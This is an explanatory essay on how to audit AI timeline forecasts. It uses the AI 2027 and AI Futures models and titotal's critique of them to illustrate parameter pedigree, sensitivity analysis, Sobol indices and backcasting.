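- **Validation**: from no check (0) to comparison with independent measurements over a long record (4).

Five of the AI 2027 parameters might score as follows. The last comes from the more complicated method, which adds time for abilities that benchmarks don't test.

| Parameter | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation |
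|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current 80% horizon (15 minutes) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Doubling time (4.5 months) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Time to become fast and cheap enough (4 months) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lifland's required horizon (10 years) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Other task difficulty gaps" (5.5 months) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The current horizon scores only 2 as a proxy because METR's tasks differ from a company's daily work. The doubling time starts from fitted trends, but the authors don't say how much weight each trend received, so nobody else could reproduce the blend. The last row is Lifland's allowance for "unknown unknowns", which by definition has no evidence behind it. Its zeros don't justify deleting it, because that would mean assuming that nothing has been overlooked, which is a less plausible guess than 5.5 months.

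Another assessor could reasonably set most of these scores a point higher or lower. For this reason, NUSAP practitioners ask several experts to score separately and then discuss where they differ. They also compare each parameter's pedigree with its influence on the result, since a weak pedigree matters little if the parameter hardly affects the result.

Scoring pedigree separately from spread reveals numbers that look more certain than they are. Lifland's required horizon has a poor pedigree, but its very wide interval shows readers that it is uncertain. The 10% change in each doubling had an equally poor pedigree and no interval until Lifland added one in May 2025.

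### A fitted curve that the simulation never used

Lifland and Jurkovic preferred their more complicated method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts with the date on which AI saturates RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems. They define saturation as a score of 1.5 on five of the seven problems, which they take to be about the level of the best human. The method then adds the time AI needs to handle month-long projects, followed by the time to close six further gaps, such as working in huge codebases or without ready-made tests.

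To find the saturation date, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve to the record scores on RE-Bench, the latest of which was about 0.6. They set the curve's ceiling at about 2.0, and it reached 1.5, the score they counted as saturation, sometime in 2026. When titotal let a program choose the ceiling, the curve levelled off close to the existing record. That ceiling is too low to be believable, because a tenth of human attempts had scored above roughly 1.22. Lifland and Jurkovic were therefore right to base theirs on something other than the record scores. But with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never saturate the benchmark. Lifland and Jurkovic originally wrote that changing the ceiling made little difference, but they had only tried values from 1.75 to 2.25. In December 2025 they added the words "within this range" to that claim.

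None of this affected the forecast. In the code, titotal found that the saturation date came from an interval each forecaster supplied, and that no function used the RE-Bench scores.

| Source of the saturation date | 80% interval |
|---|---|
| Logistic fit | Early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Jurkovic's input to the simulation | August 2025 to November 2026 |
| Lifland's and FutureSearch's input | September 2025 to January 2031 |

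titotal at first called this the clearest falsehood in the write-up, believing that the authors had left the parameter out. In fact the forecasters' intervals were in a table in the section on RE-Bench. titotal corrected the critique and apologised for the word "falsehood", but maintained that the write-up gave readers the impression that the fit fed the simulation.

Lifland replied that the fit had "informed" the estimates. This is plausible for his own interval, which contains the fit's. The fit's interval reflects only uncertainty about the ceiling, so a forecaster who believed the fit would still want a wider one. Jurkovic's interval is harder to explain because it starts and ends earlier than the fit's. According to the write-up, the fit is probably a little too fast, because METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025. That is a reason to expect saturation later than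 the fit implies.

Nobody can check the claim that the fit "informed" the intervals, because no rule connects the two. A reader cannot work out how different scores would have changed the intervals. A forecaster who wants to adjust a fit can avoid this problem by putting the adjustment into the code, for example as "the fitted date plus three months". New scores would then change the forecast, and critics could dispute the three months separately.

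### Other mismatches in the same model

The six gaps after the time-horizon step rest on even less data. Lifland and Jurkovic say that they had better data on cost and speed than on the other gaps, which they estimated "much less rigorously". At the 2024 pace of progress, the central estimates add up to about 17 months for Jurkovic, 25 for Lifland and 62 for FutureSearch's forecasters. The median of a sum is not exactly the sum of the medians, but the comparison roughly holds. Forecasters with much the same evidence therefore differed by a factor of almost four.

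An inventory can also show that a model uses two values for the same quantity. To estimate the gap for complex codebases, the authors assumed that horizons would be doubling every three months by then. But the simulation calculates its own doubling time, which titotal estimates would have fallen to about 1.2 months by that point in the runs where doublings speed up.

In another place the code did not do what its authors intended. The model needs a value for how much AI speeds up research at each point between today and the superhuman coder. If AI multiplies the pace of progress by 1.1 today and by 8.5 at the milestone, the authors wanted the extra speed, 0.1 today and 7.5 at the end, to grow exponentially. Halfway there, this gives

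1 + 0.1 × √(7.5 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 1.87

The code left out the step of subtracting 1 and adding it back, and calculated

1.1 × √(8.5 ÷ 1.1) ≈ 3.06

Both endpoints were correct, so nobody would have found the error by checking the parameter table. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the error changed the median forecast by about nine months.

### A graph that no version of the model produced

The best-known graph of the AI 2027 forecast failed the last part of the comparison. It showed a steeply rising curve through past time horizons, and appeared on the scenario's website beside an explanation of why the authors expected a superhuman coder in early 2027. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote the scenario's text, published a version as "AI 2027's prediction". Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario, posted a version with a new AI system added and called the result consistent with the forecast.

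titotal could find nothing in the code that drew the curve. Its caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%. The model forecast only 80% horizons, but some versions of the graph showed 50% horizons, one of them labelled as 80% until titotal pointed out the mistake. The version on the website left out METR's two earliest systems and gave the latest one a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15. Lifland confirmed that the curve had not come from the timelines model and said that it was meant to give "a rough sense" of it. He then plotted real simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, and agreed that the published curve did not represent them.

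A rough illustrative curve does little harm unless someone uses it to score the forecast. Alexander and Kokotajlo presented the new results as weak evidence for the model, but a system whose horizon falls on the curve is evidence only for the curve. Testing the model would have required comparing the results with the range of horizons that its simulations gave for the same date.

### The AI Futures Model

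The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to this model, divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. The first ends with the automated coder. The second ends when AI matches the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, and can therefore do all AI research. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers until it far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task.

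The same equations run through all three. The modellers measure capability in effective compute, and its algorithmic part, software efficiency, grows according to

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ (software efficiency)^β

Research effort is research taste multiplied by the rate at which a company can run experiments, which depends on coding labour and compute for experiments. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth that the same effort produces. In the equation, AI first adds coding labour and later improves research taste.

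The modellers use METR's trend only to set the effective compute that an automated coder needs. They convert the trend from calendar time to effective compute and extend it to the horizon they think an automated coder requires. They then assume that the share of coding tasks AI can do rises along a logistic curve, reaching 100% at that level of effective compute.

| Stage | Evidence behind it | Main judgements |
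|---|---|---|
| Automating coding | METR's trend; past growth in compute and research staff | The required horizon; whether doublings get easier; future growth in compute and staff |
| Automating research taste | How fast AI has moved through the human range on other skills | AI's taste when the automated coder arrives; whether taste improves like the other skills |
| After full automation | Estimates of recent software progress | How much more the best researchers achieve than typical ones; whether the equations still hold far beyond human ability |

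The authors acknowledge that only some of the parameters have an empirical basis and that "the rest are intuitive guesses". Kokotajlo says he doesn't know whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough for an automated coder or whether it would need a horizon of 100 years. He would rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding, if somebody measured it well every six months. That would replace the required horizon, which nobody can measure, with data researchers could collect.

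Lifland's method for setting one of the guesses shows that judgement can be more or less disciplined. The model uses a factor for how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* recounts that he estimated the difficulty of several jumps in task length without first working out what his answers implied. Comparing a jump from one to four hours with a jump from one to four weeks gave a factor of about 0.93. Comparing the jump in weeks with a jump from one to four years gave about 0.7. He settled on 0.92, partly because 0.7 fits the past badly. This is still a guess, and Lifland does not call it strong evidence, but other people can repeat the exercise. The gap between his two answers also suggests that a single constant factor does not describe his beliefs.

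Guesses matter even more in the final stage, where the outcome can depend on the ratio of two guesses. Suppose that AI's research taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before. Lifland's central values are 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. If m were above 0.315, each would take less time than the last. The value of m depends on how much better top researchers are than typical ones and on how fast AI acquires taste. The estimate of that speed comes from an analogy with other skills, and the uncertainty is wide enough that doublings get shorter in 38% of Lifland's simulations.

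### The adjustment after the model has run

Lifland made one more judgement after the simulation had finished. With his parameters, the median date for the automated coder was late 2030. He set his own forecast about a year and a half later, at mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain unknown errors and because it leaves out the possibility that training data will run short. He also moved the 90th-percentile date from 2062 to 2085. Anyone who cites 2032 as the model's prediction is therefore including his adjustment.

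Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides. He had private information that pointed to earlier dates, and an intuition that the milestone was less than five years away, though he suspected the intuition was wrong. Outsiders cannot assess the private information, so they cannot tell what it is based on.

Such adjustments can be sensible. Lifland had made one before, forecasting a superhuman coder in 2030 when the AI 2027 model gave him December 2028. He now thinks 2030 looks more right, though no superhuman coder had arrived when he said so. The AI Futures Project explained the new adjustments and published a list of the ones Lifland considered, whereas titotal complained that AI 2027 gave an "all-things-considered" forecast without showing how it was derived from the models. An inventory should list the final adjustment as a parameter, with its size and the reasons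 for it.

### Whether guessed parameters are legitimate

In their reply to titotal, the authors defend modelling with guesses by saying that the alternative is "vibes", and that vibes with a model are better than vibes alone. Readers of an explicit model can see which considerations its authors weighed and how, so they can find mistakes. For example, titotal's critique led the authors to the interpolation error, and they paid titotal $500 for pointing out mistakes. The correction had a definite size, and nobody could have corrected a hunch that way.

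This shows that explicit forecasts are easier to correct, but not that they are more accurate. A pure hunch would not have contained the interpolation error. The AI Futures Project's "best guess" is that quantitative trend extrapolation has a better record than intuition alone. Even if so, that record comes from simpler methods and doesn't automatically apply to a model whose parameters are mostly set by hand. The argument also assumes that critics can see the real reasoning. For RE-Bench they could not, because the published analysis was a curve fit, while the simulation used a number the forecasters had chosen by judgement.

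titotal's objection is that such models make guesses look rigorous. A casual reader sees data, graphs and simulations, and takes the date for a well-founded extrapolation. A more complicated model also has to justify its complications, or its authors risk "smuggling in the answer" they want. The unused fit and the borrowed graph support the charge about appearances, and neither requires any bad faith. In December 2025, eight months after publication, Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer to the write-up saying that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

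If well-informed people choose parameters that match what they already expect, the resulting date is evidence of their expectations. A reader who also treats the date as independent support for those expectations counts the same opinion twice. Clearly labelling which parameters rest on judgement would prevent this, so the objection applies most strongly to how the authors presented their model. It does not show that a clearly labelled model is worse than no model, and titotal declined to offer an alternative forecast.

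Some defenders claim only that the model was a consistency check. On this view, the authors already had reasons to expect rapid progress and used the model to see whether their scenario required an implausible break with existing trends. A model full of guesses can do that, but passing the check is weak evidence, because it is also passed by titotal's six curves, whose dates range from 2026 to never.

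The AI Futures Project also argues that people need forecasts to make decisions. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to act on some belief about when AGI will arrive, because ignoring the question amounts to assuming that it is far off. titotal recommends plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project agrees, and adds that such plans must then cover early arrival too. This argument shows that people need rough probabilities, but it doesn't show that this model's probabilities are good enough for every choice. After corrections to the simpler AI 2027 method, the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30% with Lifland's parameters. A change of that size wouldn't affect a precaution worth taking at 10%, but it would rule out a plan that makes sense only above 50%.

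## Changing the inputs to see what moves the answer

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a forecast depends on each input, which an inventory of parameters and their sources doesn't show. A modeller changes an input, reruns the model and sees how far the forecast date moves. Absurd values are often the most revealing. If a reader replaces a measurement with a value that should push the milestone far into the future, and the date hardly moves, then the forecast depends little on that measurement. System dynamics modellers call the general version of this check the extreme-condition test.

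The AI 2027 model is a good subject for it, because one of its two main curves is simple enough to solve by hand.

### A curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date

In the superexponential version of the time-horizon method, the first doubling takes T₀ months, and each later doubling takes a fixed fraction a less time than the one before. The time for n doublings is a geometric series:

T₀ + T₀(1 − a) + T₀(1 − a)² + … + T₀(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹ = (T₀ ÷ a) × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ)

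As n grows, (1 − a)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T₀ ÷ a months, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. With the model's central values, T₀ = 4.5 months and a = 0.1, that time is 45 months.

titotal rearranged the series to give the horizon H at any time t, starting from H₀:

H = H₀ × (1 − a × t ÷ T₀)^(ln 2 ÷ ln(1 − a))

The exponent is negative, about −6.6 when a is 0.1, so the horizon becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero. The formula is meaningless beyond that point, and titotal got a complex number from it for 2030. The time limit, T₀ ÷ a, doesn't depend on the current horizon or the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Changing those two inputs affects the wait for a superhuman coder but can't push it past 45 months.

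The next table gives the wait for a horizon of ten work-years (20,000 hours), leaving out any speedup of research by AI.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Wait if each doubling takes 10% less time | Wait on a plain exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 37 months | 73 months |
| 1 second | 26.1 | 42 months | 117 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 45 months | 234 months |

Starting at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, a value 60 billion times smaller, delays the superexponential forecast by eight months and the exponential forecast by 161 months, or more than 13 years. A more realistic error, such as a METR measurement twice the true value, would change the superexponential forecast by less than a month.

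The full simulation also lets AI speed up research, which reduces these differences further. In the original code, the speed of progress depends on what fraction of the required progress is complete, so the speedup shortens every wait by the same proportion. With Lifland's central values, the waits are roughly halved. Starting at 15 nanoseconds would then add about four months.

### Fifteen nanoseconds in the full simulation

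A Reddit user, mambo-12345, put this starting value into the real code. According to titotal, the forecast for a superhuman coder still peaked in the middle of 2026, with a median of 2035.

The peak and the median are nine years apart because the simulation mixes different curves. Lifland originally gave the superexponential curve a 45% chance, a plain exponential 45% and a curve with lengthening doublings 10%. Each superexponential run ends by its own limit, so these runs cluster in a few early years and form the peak. The other runs need dozens of extra full-length doublings and spread out over decades. If all the superexponential runs finish first, they are the first 45% of results, and the median falls only 9% of the way into the remaining runs.

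As a defender of the model could point out, the absurd input did move the median, which was originally August 2027 with Lifland's parameters. But it barely moved the most likely date, which matters more for the claim Lifland and Jurkovic were making. They linked the model to the scenario by stressing that all their model-based forecasts had 2027 among the most likely years for a superhuman coder, and the current horizon hardly affects which years are most likely.

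Changing an input can also have a large effect on a forecast without moving its peak. When titotal compared Lifland's results from the benchmarks-and-gaps method with and without the research speedup, the peak stayed in the same place, but the median was four years later without the speedup. titotal suspected that the fixed gaps produced the peak. Anyone reporting a sensitivity test should therefore give several percentiles, or the probability of arrival by a few chosen dates.

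### The authors' answer to the nanosecond test

In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the modellers argue that the test should not change the horizon alone. They believe that doublings get easier because of what AI systems can already do, so the doubling time depends on the horizon. A world with a much shorter horizon would be further back on the same curve and have a longer doubling time. They recommend shifting the whole curve to the right, so that when it reaches a 15-minute horizon, its doubling time is the one observed today.

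If the 10% rule is run backwards from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling takes about 16 years, and the horizon takes about 159 years to climb back to 15 minutes. The forecast, which barely depended on the starting horizon before, now depends on it very heavily. For a realistic error, the change is smaller but still important. If the true horizon today were half the measured one, the shifted forecast would move by five months instead of less than one.

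This is a consistent way to use the curve, but the original simulation did not use it. Anyone who entered a new horizon measurement also had to work out a new doubling time by hand. The reply also assumes that the ease of a doubling depends on the horizon already reached, which is the point in dispute.

### Why the authors expect doublings to get easier

Their main argument starts from an AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length. Such an AI would succeed more than 80% of the time on even the longest tasks, so its 80% horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve is still finite at any finite amount of effective compute, so if developers can build this AI with a finite amount, the curve has to become steeper than an exponential before then. The authors think it would steepen gradually rather than jump at the end.

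*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* tests the idea on imaginary human coders who work 100 times as fast as normal ones. If such a coder can make 100 independent attempts in the time allowed and recognise a success, a 2% chance of success per attempt gives an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Lifland concludes that an AI far better than people would probably have an infinite horizon, although he isn't certain that long tasks behave this way.

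The conclusion depends on how testers define a horizon. METR takes its task lengths mainly from people who completed the tasks. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, interviewer Daniel Filan described a task that one person in 10,000 can do in an hour and an AI can do 30% of the time. The AI is far better than people at this task, but a set of such tasks would put its 50% horizon below an hour. Lifland prefers a definition that assumes a typical specialist will eventually finish. That definition makes the argument stronger, but METR's chart doesn't use it.

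The second argument is that moving from one-minute to two-minute tasks requires many separate pieces of knowledge, while moving from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires getting better at planning, dividing the work and correcting mistakes. These skills help with every part of a long project, so one improvement should lengthen the horizon a lot. titotal doubts this for language models, which learn from examples, because there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. An amateur can copy a week's work from tutorials, but a year-long project takes someone with years of experience.

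Neither argument establishes when the curve would bend towards infinity. It could stay close to an exponential for 20 years first. Filan asked Lifland, one of the model's makers, whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past equally well and put the infinite horizon in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland said this problem is unavoidable until forecasters find a trend that more of them agree on how to extrapolate. He also said that his belief in eventual superexponential growth was "not really sensitive to the past data", although he gives some weight to fitting it. The shape of the curve therefore depends mostly on an argument rather than on the measurements.

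The argument can be checked against METR's logistic curves. If AI systems are catching up with people at sustained work, their success rate should fall less steeply as tasks get longer, giving the curves a smaller β. In August 2026 Lifland told AXRP that this did not seem to be happening yet.

### What changed after the criticism

Lifland now describes the fixed 10% shortening as crude. The team set the factor to 0.9 because it seemed roughly reasonable. His May 2025 revision gave the percentage a range and let the acceleration start later. About a quarter of its runs were superexponential from the beginning, a tenth had doublings that took longer and longer, and most of the rest became superexponential after reaching some longer horizon.

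The delay partly fixes the insensitivity. Suppose doublings start to shorten at a horizon of 7.5 hours, one of the possible thresholds in the revised code. Growing from 15 minutes to 7.5 hours takes 22 months at a steady 4.5 months per doubling, and growing from there to ten work-years takes another 31 months. Starting at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes would now add the full 161 months. But the quarter of runs that accelerate immediately are still insensitive to the starting horizon. titotal also objected that the new rule undermined one of the original reasons for the curve, because the recent speedup in METR's data cannot be evidence that the acceleration has begun if growth is still exponential today.

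In the AI Futures Model, Lifland gives superexponential growth a probability of about 90%, up from 45%. The two figures are not comparable, because the new one covers a wide range of shortening factors, and the size of the factor affects the forecast much more than whether the curve counts as superexponential. With a factor of 0.99, for example, growth is superexponential because each doubling of the time horizon takes 1% less time than the last. But the horizon still takes 68 months to grow from 15 minutes to ten work-years, only five months less than with plain exponential growth.

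### Changing one input at a time

The nanosecond test changes one input and holds the others at their central values. The most common kind of sensitivity analysis does this for each input in turn. The table applies it to the superexponential curve, again without the research speedup. The middle two ranges are the authors' 80% intervals, using Lifland's for the required horizon. The other two ranges are illustrative.

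| Input | Range tried | Wait for the required horizon | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current horizon | 30 minutes to 7.5 minutes | 36 to 38 months | 2 months |
| Required horizon | 1 month to 1,200 years | 28 to 41 months | 13 months |
| First doubling time | 2.5 to 9 months | 21 to 74 months | 53 months |
| Shortening per doubling | 20% to 5% | 22 to 51 months | 29 months |

The test shows that data affect this forecast through the doubling time, which the authors blended from METR's trends, but hardly at all through the current horizon. The guessed percentage is the next most important input. Lifland's very wide uncertainty about the required horizon matters little here, though on a plain exponential the same range would shift the date by more than five years.

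Changing one input at a time misses interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Halving the current horizon delays the milestone by 4.5 months if every doubling takes the same time, by less than a month if each takes 10% less time than the one before, and by under four days if each takes 20% less. A modeller who tests the current horizon only with doublings that shorten by 10% would report that it never matters.

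Changing one input at a time explores a smaller share of the possible combinations as a model gains inputs. Saltelli and Annoni (2010) show this with geometry in *How to avoid a perfunctory sensitivity analysis*. If the possible values of all the inputs form a box with the central values in the middle, changes to one input at a time stay inside the largest sphere that fits in the box. With two inputs, the sphere is a circle that covers 79% of a square. With nine, the number titotal counted in the AI 2027 method, it covers 0.6% of the box. Almost all combinations of several unusual values lie outside it.

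### Dividing up the uncertainty

Variance-based methods change all the inputs together. The modeller runs the simulation many times with random values and asks how much of the variance in the output each input explains. The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol developed the standard measures in the early 1990s. For an output Y and an input X, the first-order Sobol index is

S = Var(E[Y | X]) ÷ Var(Y)

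E[Y | X] is the average output Y when the input X has a particular value and the other inputs vary. If that average changes a lot as X changes, X explains much of the variance in Y. The total index also includes the variance that X produces through interactions with other inputs.

In a hypothetical model, the wait for a milestone is the number of doublings it requires multiplied by the doubling time. The doubling time is equally likely to be four or six months, and the number of doublings is equally likely to be eight or 16.

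| | 8 doublings | 16 doublings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months each | 32 months | 64 months | 48 months |
| 6 months each | 48 months | 96 months | 72 months |
| Average | 40 months | 80 months | 60 months |

The four outcomes have a variance of 560. The averages for the two doubling times, 48 and 72, have a variance of 144, so the first-order index of the doubling time is 144 ÷ 560, or 26%. The averages for the two numbers of doublings, 40 and 80, have a variance of 400, so the index of the number of doublings is 71%. The remaining 3% comes from the interaction between the two inputs, because an extra two months per doubling matters more when there are more doublings. If the doubling time came from measurements and the number of doublings from a guess about the required horizon, the guess would account for most of the uncertainty.

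In a larger model, a modeller can put all the measured inputs in one group and all the guessed inputs in another, then calculate an index for each group. For example, a simplified version of the AI 2027 method could leave out the research speedup and the time to become cheap and fast, give the exponential and the 10% superexponential equal chances, and draw the doubling time and required horizon from Lifland's ranges. In this version, the doubling time accounts for about half of the variance in the wait. The two guesses, about the required horizon and the type of curve, together account for 39%, and interactions between the doubling time and the guesses account for the remaining 11%.

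These shares can mislead because an input that never varies cannot explain any variance. The current horizon gets 0% because the original code fixed it at 15 minutes. The 10% shortening was also fixed and gets 0%, although it is one of the most influential numbers in the model. If a modeller gives a guess a single value instead of a range, this analysis will not show its influence.

An input can also account for a small share of the variance because it was measured well. If the forecast date depended strongly on a quantity known to within 1%, that quantity would contribute almost no variance, but the forecast would still follow the data. Finding out what drives a forecast therefore takes both a Sobol index, which shows which input's uncertainty matters, and a test with altered data, which shows whether a different measurement would have changed the answer.

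In some runs of an AI forecasting model, the milestone arrives after many decades or never, and a few such runs can dominate the variance or make it infinite. A yes-or-no output, such as whether the milestone arrives by 2030, is safer to analyse. The usual formulas also assume that inputs vary independently, but some parameters in the AI Futures Model are linked by design. Lifland explains in the AXRP interview that if coding turns out to need little extra compute and algorithmic progress to automate, the later steps to superintelligence probably need less too. Linked inputs have overlapping shares of the variance, so a modeller must decide how to divide the overlap before adding the shares up.

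### Results from published models

Modellers have published several tests of this kind, mostly changing a single assumption. When the AI 2027 team reran its original time-horizon method with median values, the superexponential curve predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the exponential curve predicted one 20 months later, in September 2028. Without the research speedup, the gap is 36 months, so the speedup hides part of the disagreement between the two curves.

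The AI Futures Model is more sensitive to the choice. With Kokotajlo's other parameters unchanged, replacing the superexponential with an exponential delays the automated coder by five years, to 2034. But an exponential with the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, gives 2030. In this model, the guess about the curve's shape and the choice of data have effects of about the same size. Kokotajlo doubted that the other parameters should stay the same in such a test, because a different slope would also change his view of what a given horizon means, and therefore of which horizon an automated coder would need.

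The same model gives a sensible answer at one extreme. Lifland recalls that with unlimited coding labour and today's level of research taste, it predicts an R&D uplift of only about 15. A company that can write any program instantly still has to choose which experiments to run and wait for computers to run them. The model's equations include these limits, so the uplift stays finite, whereas it would be infinite if progress were proportional to coding labour.

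In Davidson's takeoff model and GATE, the main guess is the training compute that full automation needs. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, each tenfold increase in this requirement delays full automation by about a year. Brain-based estimates of the requirement vary so widely that choosing among them can shift the date by a decade or more. GATE gives a date of 2034 with its median settings. The measured inputs also matter. Davidson's median shifted by ten years after corrections to key parameters, which the AI Futures Project cites as evidence that large errors are normal in this field.

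Visitors to the AI Futures Model's website can run such tests by changing its parameters. It is useful to start with the measured inputs, making each one much better and then much worse than its real value, and then do the same with the guesses. If the forecast date changes only when the guesses do, it mostly reflects the authors' judgement. Like any test that changes one input at a time, this can miss effects that appear only when several inputs change together. Visitors can also easily keep adjusting the sliders until the model gives the date they already expected.

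### Auditing the question as well as the numbers

A modeller can do all of this well and still be analysing the wrong model. Andrea Saltelli, a statistician who helped to develop variance-based methods, therefore proposed a broader check called sensitivity auditing. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2013) describe it in *What do I make of your latinorum?* An auditor asks what purpose the model serves, looks for unstated assumptions, and checks whether the modellers have understated or overstated the uncertainty. The auditor also asks whether the model addresses the right problem and what it leaves out.

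Asking what the timelines forecast in AI 2027 was for shows that METR's data cannot have been the original source of the 2027 date, however the finished model uses them. No set of simulations could show this. The team wrote its first draft in early 2024, over a year before METR published its time-horizon trend. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. The timelines forecast came late in the project, when moving the scenario to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, and it served mainly to explain the team's reasoning.

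The data did influence at least one author. Lifland's median for broadly superhuman AI was in the mid-2030s a year before publication, and it moved to around 2031 after METR's trend came out and he worked on the forecast. An auditor would treat this shift separately from the date in the published story, because the measurements can change a forecaster's beliefs without determining that date.

According to titotal, the model leaves out the supply of training data, economic growth, regulation, total investment, public uptake of AI and the distribution of talent among companies. Adding them all would not necessarily improve the forecast, because each would require guesses about its parameters and how it interacts with the rest. But the published range of dates doesn't include uncertainty about any of these factors.

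Sensitivity analysis cannot find these problems because it changes a model's inputs but not its structure. No value of a turns the AI 2027 curve into one of the rival curves that fit the same points. The way the model handled the research speedup had a deeper structural fault. The original model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast for as long as the doubling lasted. Lifland later realised that this left out diminishing returns. Researchers use up the easy improvements, so the same speedup produces less progress later on. Varying the size of the speedup would have changed the forecast date but could not have exposed the error, because every run used the same faulty rule to convert the speedup into progress.

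## Testing a model on the past

Comparing a model with the past can expose a structural fault that sensitivity analysis misses. Modellers do this in two ways. In a backcast, they run the equations backwards from today to see what past they imply. In a hindcast, they start from an earlier date, use only what people knew then, and forecast a period whose outcome is now known.

A backcast checks whether a model's equations agree with history. It is quick because it needs only the finished model. But the modeller already knew that history when choosing the equations, so a good result is little more than an in-sample fit. A hindcast is closer to a test of prediction, but it takes much more work.

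### Running the AI 2027 speedup backwards

titotal ran a backcast on the part of the AI 2027 model in which AI speeds up AI research. In the original code, the speed of software research is

V = m₀ × (m₁ ÷ m₀)^(p ÷ P)

Here m₀ is the speed at the start of the simulation, m₁ is the speed when the superhuman coder arrives, p is the progress made since the start, and P is the total progress required. The equation doesn't refer to a particular year, so a negative p gives the speed at an earlier time. To get the overall speed of progress, the code averages V with the speed of compute growth, which it fixes at 1.

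The central value of m₀ was about 1.1, and titotal's backcast gave a speed of about 0.6 for 2022. titotal describes this as making current progress 66% faster than in 2022, but that would require a 2022 value of 0.66, and a rise from 0.6 to 1.1 is 83%. Neither percentage is exact, because titotal gives the 0.6 only as an approximate value. Jurkovic had estimated that chatbots and coding assistants made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster in 2022–2024 than it would have been without them, and both percentages are more than double the top of that range.

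The true mismatch is probably larger, because titotal's graph shows the overall speed, with compute averaged in, whereas 1.1 is the speed of software research alone. An overall speed of 0.6 implies a software speed of 0.2, so software research would have sped up more than fivefold in about three years.

The modellers set today's research speed, V, at 1.1 to express a 10% benefit from AI, but the equation has no baseline of 1. It is an exponential curve that passes through 1.1 today and rises to a much higher speed at the milestone, m₁, so steeply that its value a few years ago is far below 1. titotal calculates that for V to be 1 in 2022 and 1.1 today, m₁ would have to be 1.17, which would mean that superhuman coders hardly speed up research.

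This is the interpolation error that Lifland and Jurkovic later corrected. When their intended equation is run backwards, the speed of software research falls towards 1 but never below it. If m₁ is 8.5, the equation makes software research about 10% faster at the start of the simulation than in early 2022, which is within Jurkovic's range. A short backcast could therefore have revealed the error.

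Passing this check shows only that the equation matches what its authors believed about the past. The AI Futures Project has since said that its estimate of the uplift in early 2025 was too high, because it made the estimate before METR published its experiment with open-source developers. Its current estimate for late 2025 is about the same as its original estimate for early 2025.

### How two errors can produce a good fit

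titotal also compared the model's complete curves with METR's past data. The superexponential curve did not match the data once it included the research speedup. The exponential came closer, though titotal did not consider it a strong fit.

Such a comparison can be misleading, as the fit at a single point shows. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in mid-2020, had an 80% time horizon of about two seconds. The table shows when each version of the model reaches two seconds if it runs backwards from a horizon of 15 minutes in February 2025, using Jurkovic's required horizon and research speeds of 1.1 and 8.5.

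| Curve | Speedup as coded | Speedup as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 2015 | Mid-2019 |
| Plain exponential | Second half of 2020 | Late 2021 |

The exponential curve with the coding error gives the best match. Its doubling time of 4.5 months is too short for the period, since METR's long-run figure was seven months, but the faulty speedup makes past research too slow, and the two errors nearly cancel. Fixing the code worsens this curve's fit by more than a year but moves the superexponential curve from about five years too early to one year too early. One data point is not enough to choose between the corrected curves, but a modeller who kept whichever version fit best could have kept the one with the bug.

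### Whether a forecast has to fit the past

A defender could reply that the equation was never meant for 2022. Many useful models apply only after a certain point. A model of an epidemic, for example, doesn't apply before the first infection. AI gave researchers little help before 2022, so an equation for that help need not describe earlier years. titotal accepts that a strange curve can be a reasonable approximation over a short period.

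A modeller who takes this position has to state when the equation starts to apply and why. This is difficult for the AI 2027 model, in which AI is already speeding up research when the simulation starts and the same process continues to the milestone. The backcast covers about three years, while the forecast often covers more and includes far larger changes in what AI can do. If the equation fails over the shorter, better-known period, the modeller needs a strong independent reason to trust it over the longer one.

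The modellers could also defend their model by citing its wide forecast range. titotal assumes that most of METR's past data would fall within the simulations' 80% range, but objects that real data shouldn't be an edge case of a model. A wide range can contain the past data even when the central curve has the wrong shape, and readers mostly remember the central date. Modellers were already having this argument in the 1970s, when critics ran World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, backwards.

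### How to run a hindcast

A hindcast of an AI forecasting model has five steps:

1. Choose a past date and collect the measurements, papers and prices available by then, in the versions that existed at the time.
2. Set every parameter from this material by a written rule.
3. Run the model forward and keep the whole range of results, not only the median.
4. Compare the results with what happened, and with a simple rival such as "the growth of the last two years continues".
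5. Repeat from several other starting dates, because a bad model can do well once by luck.

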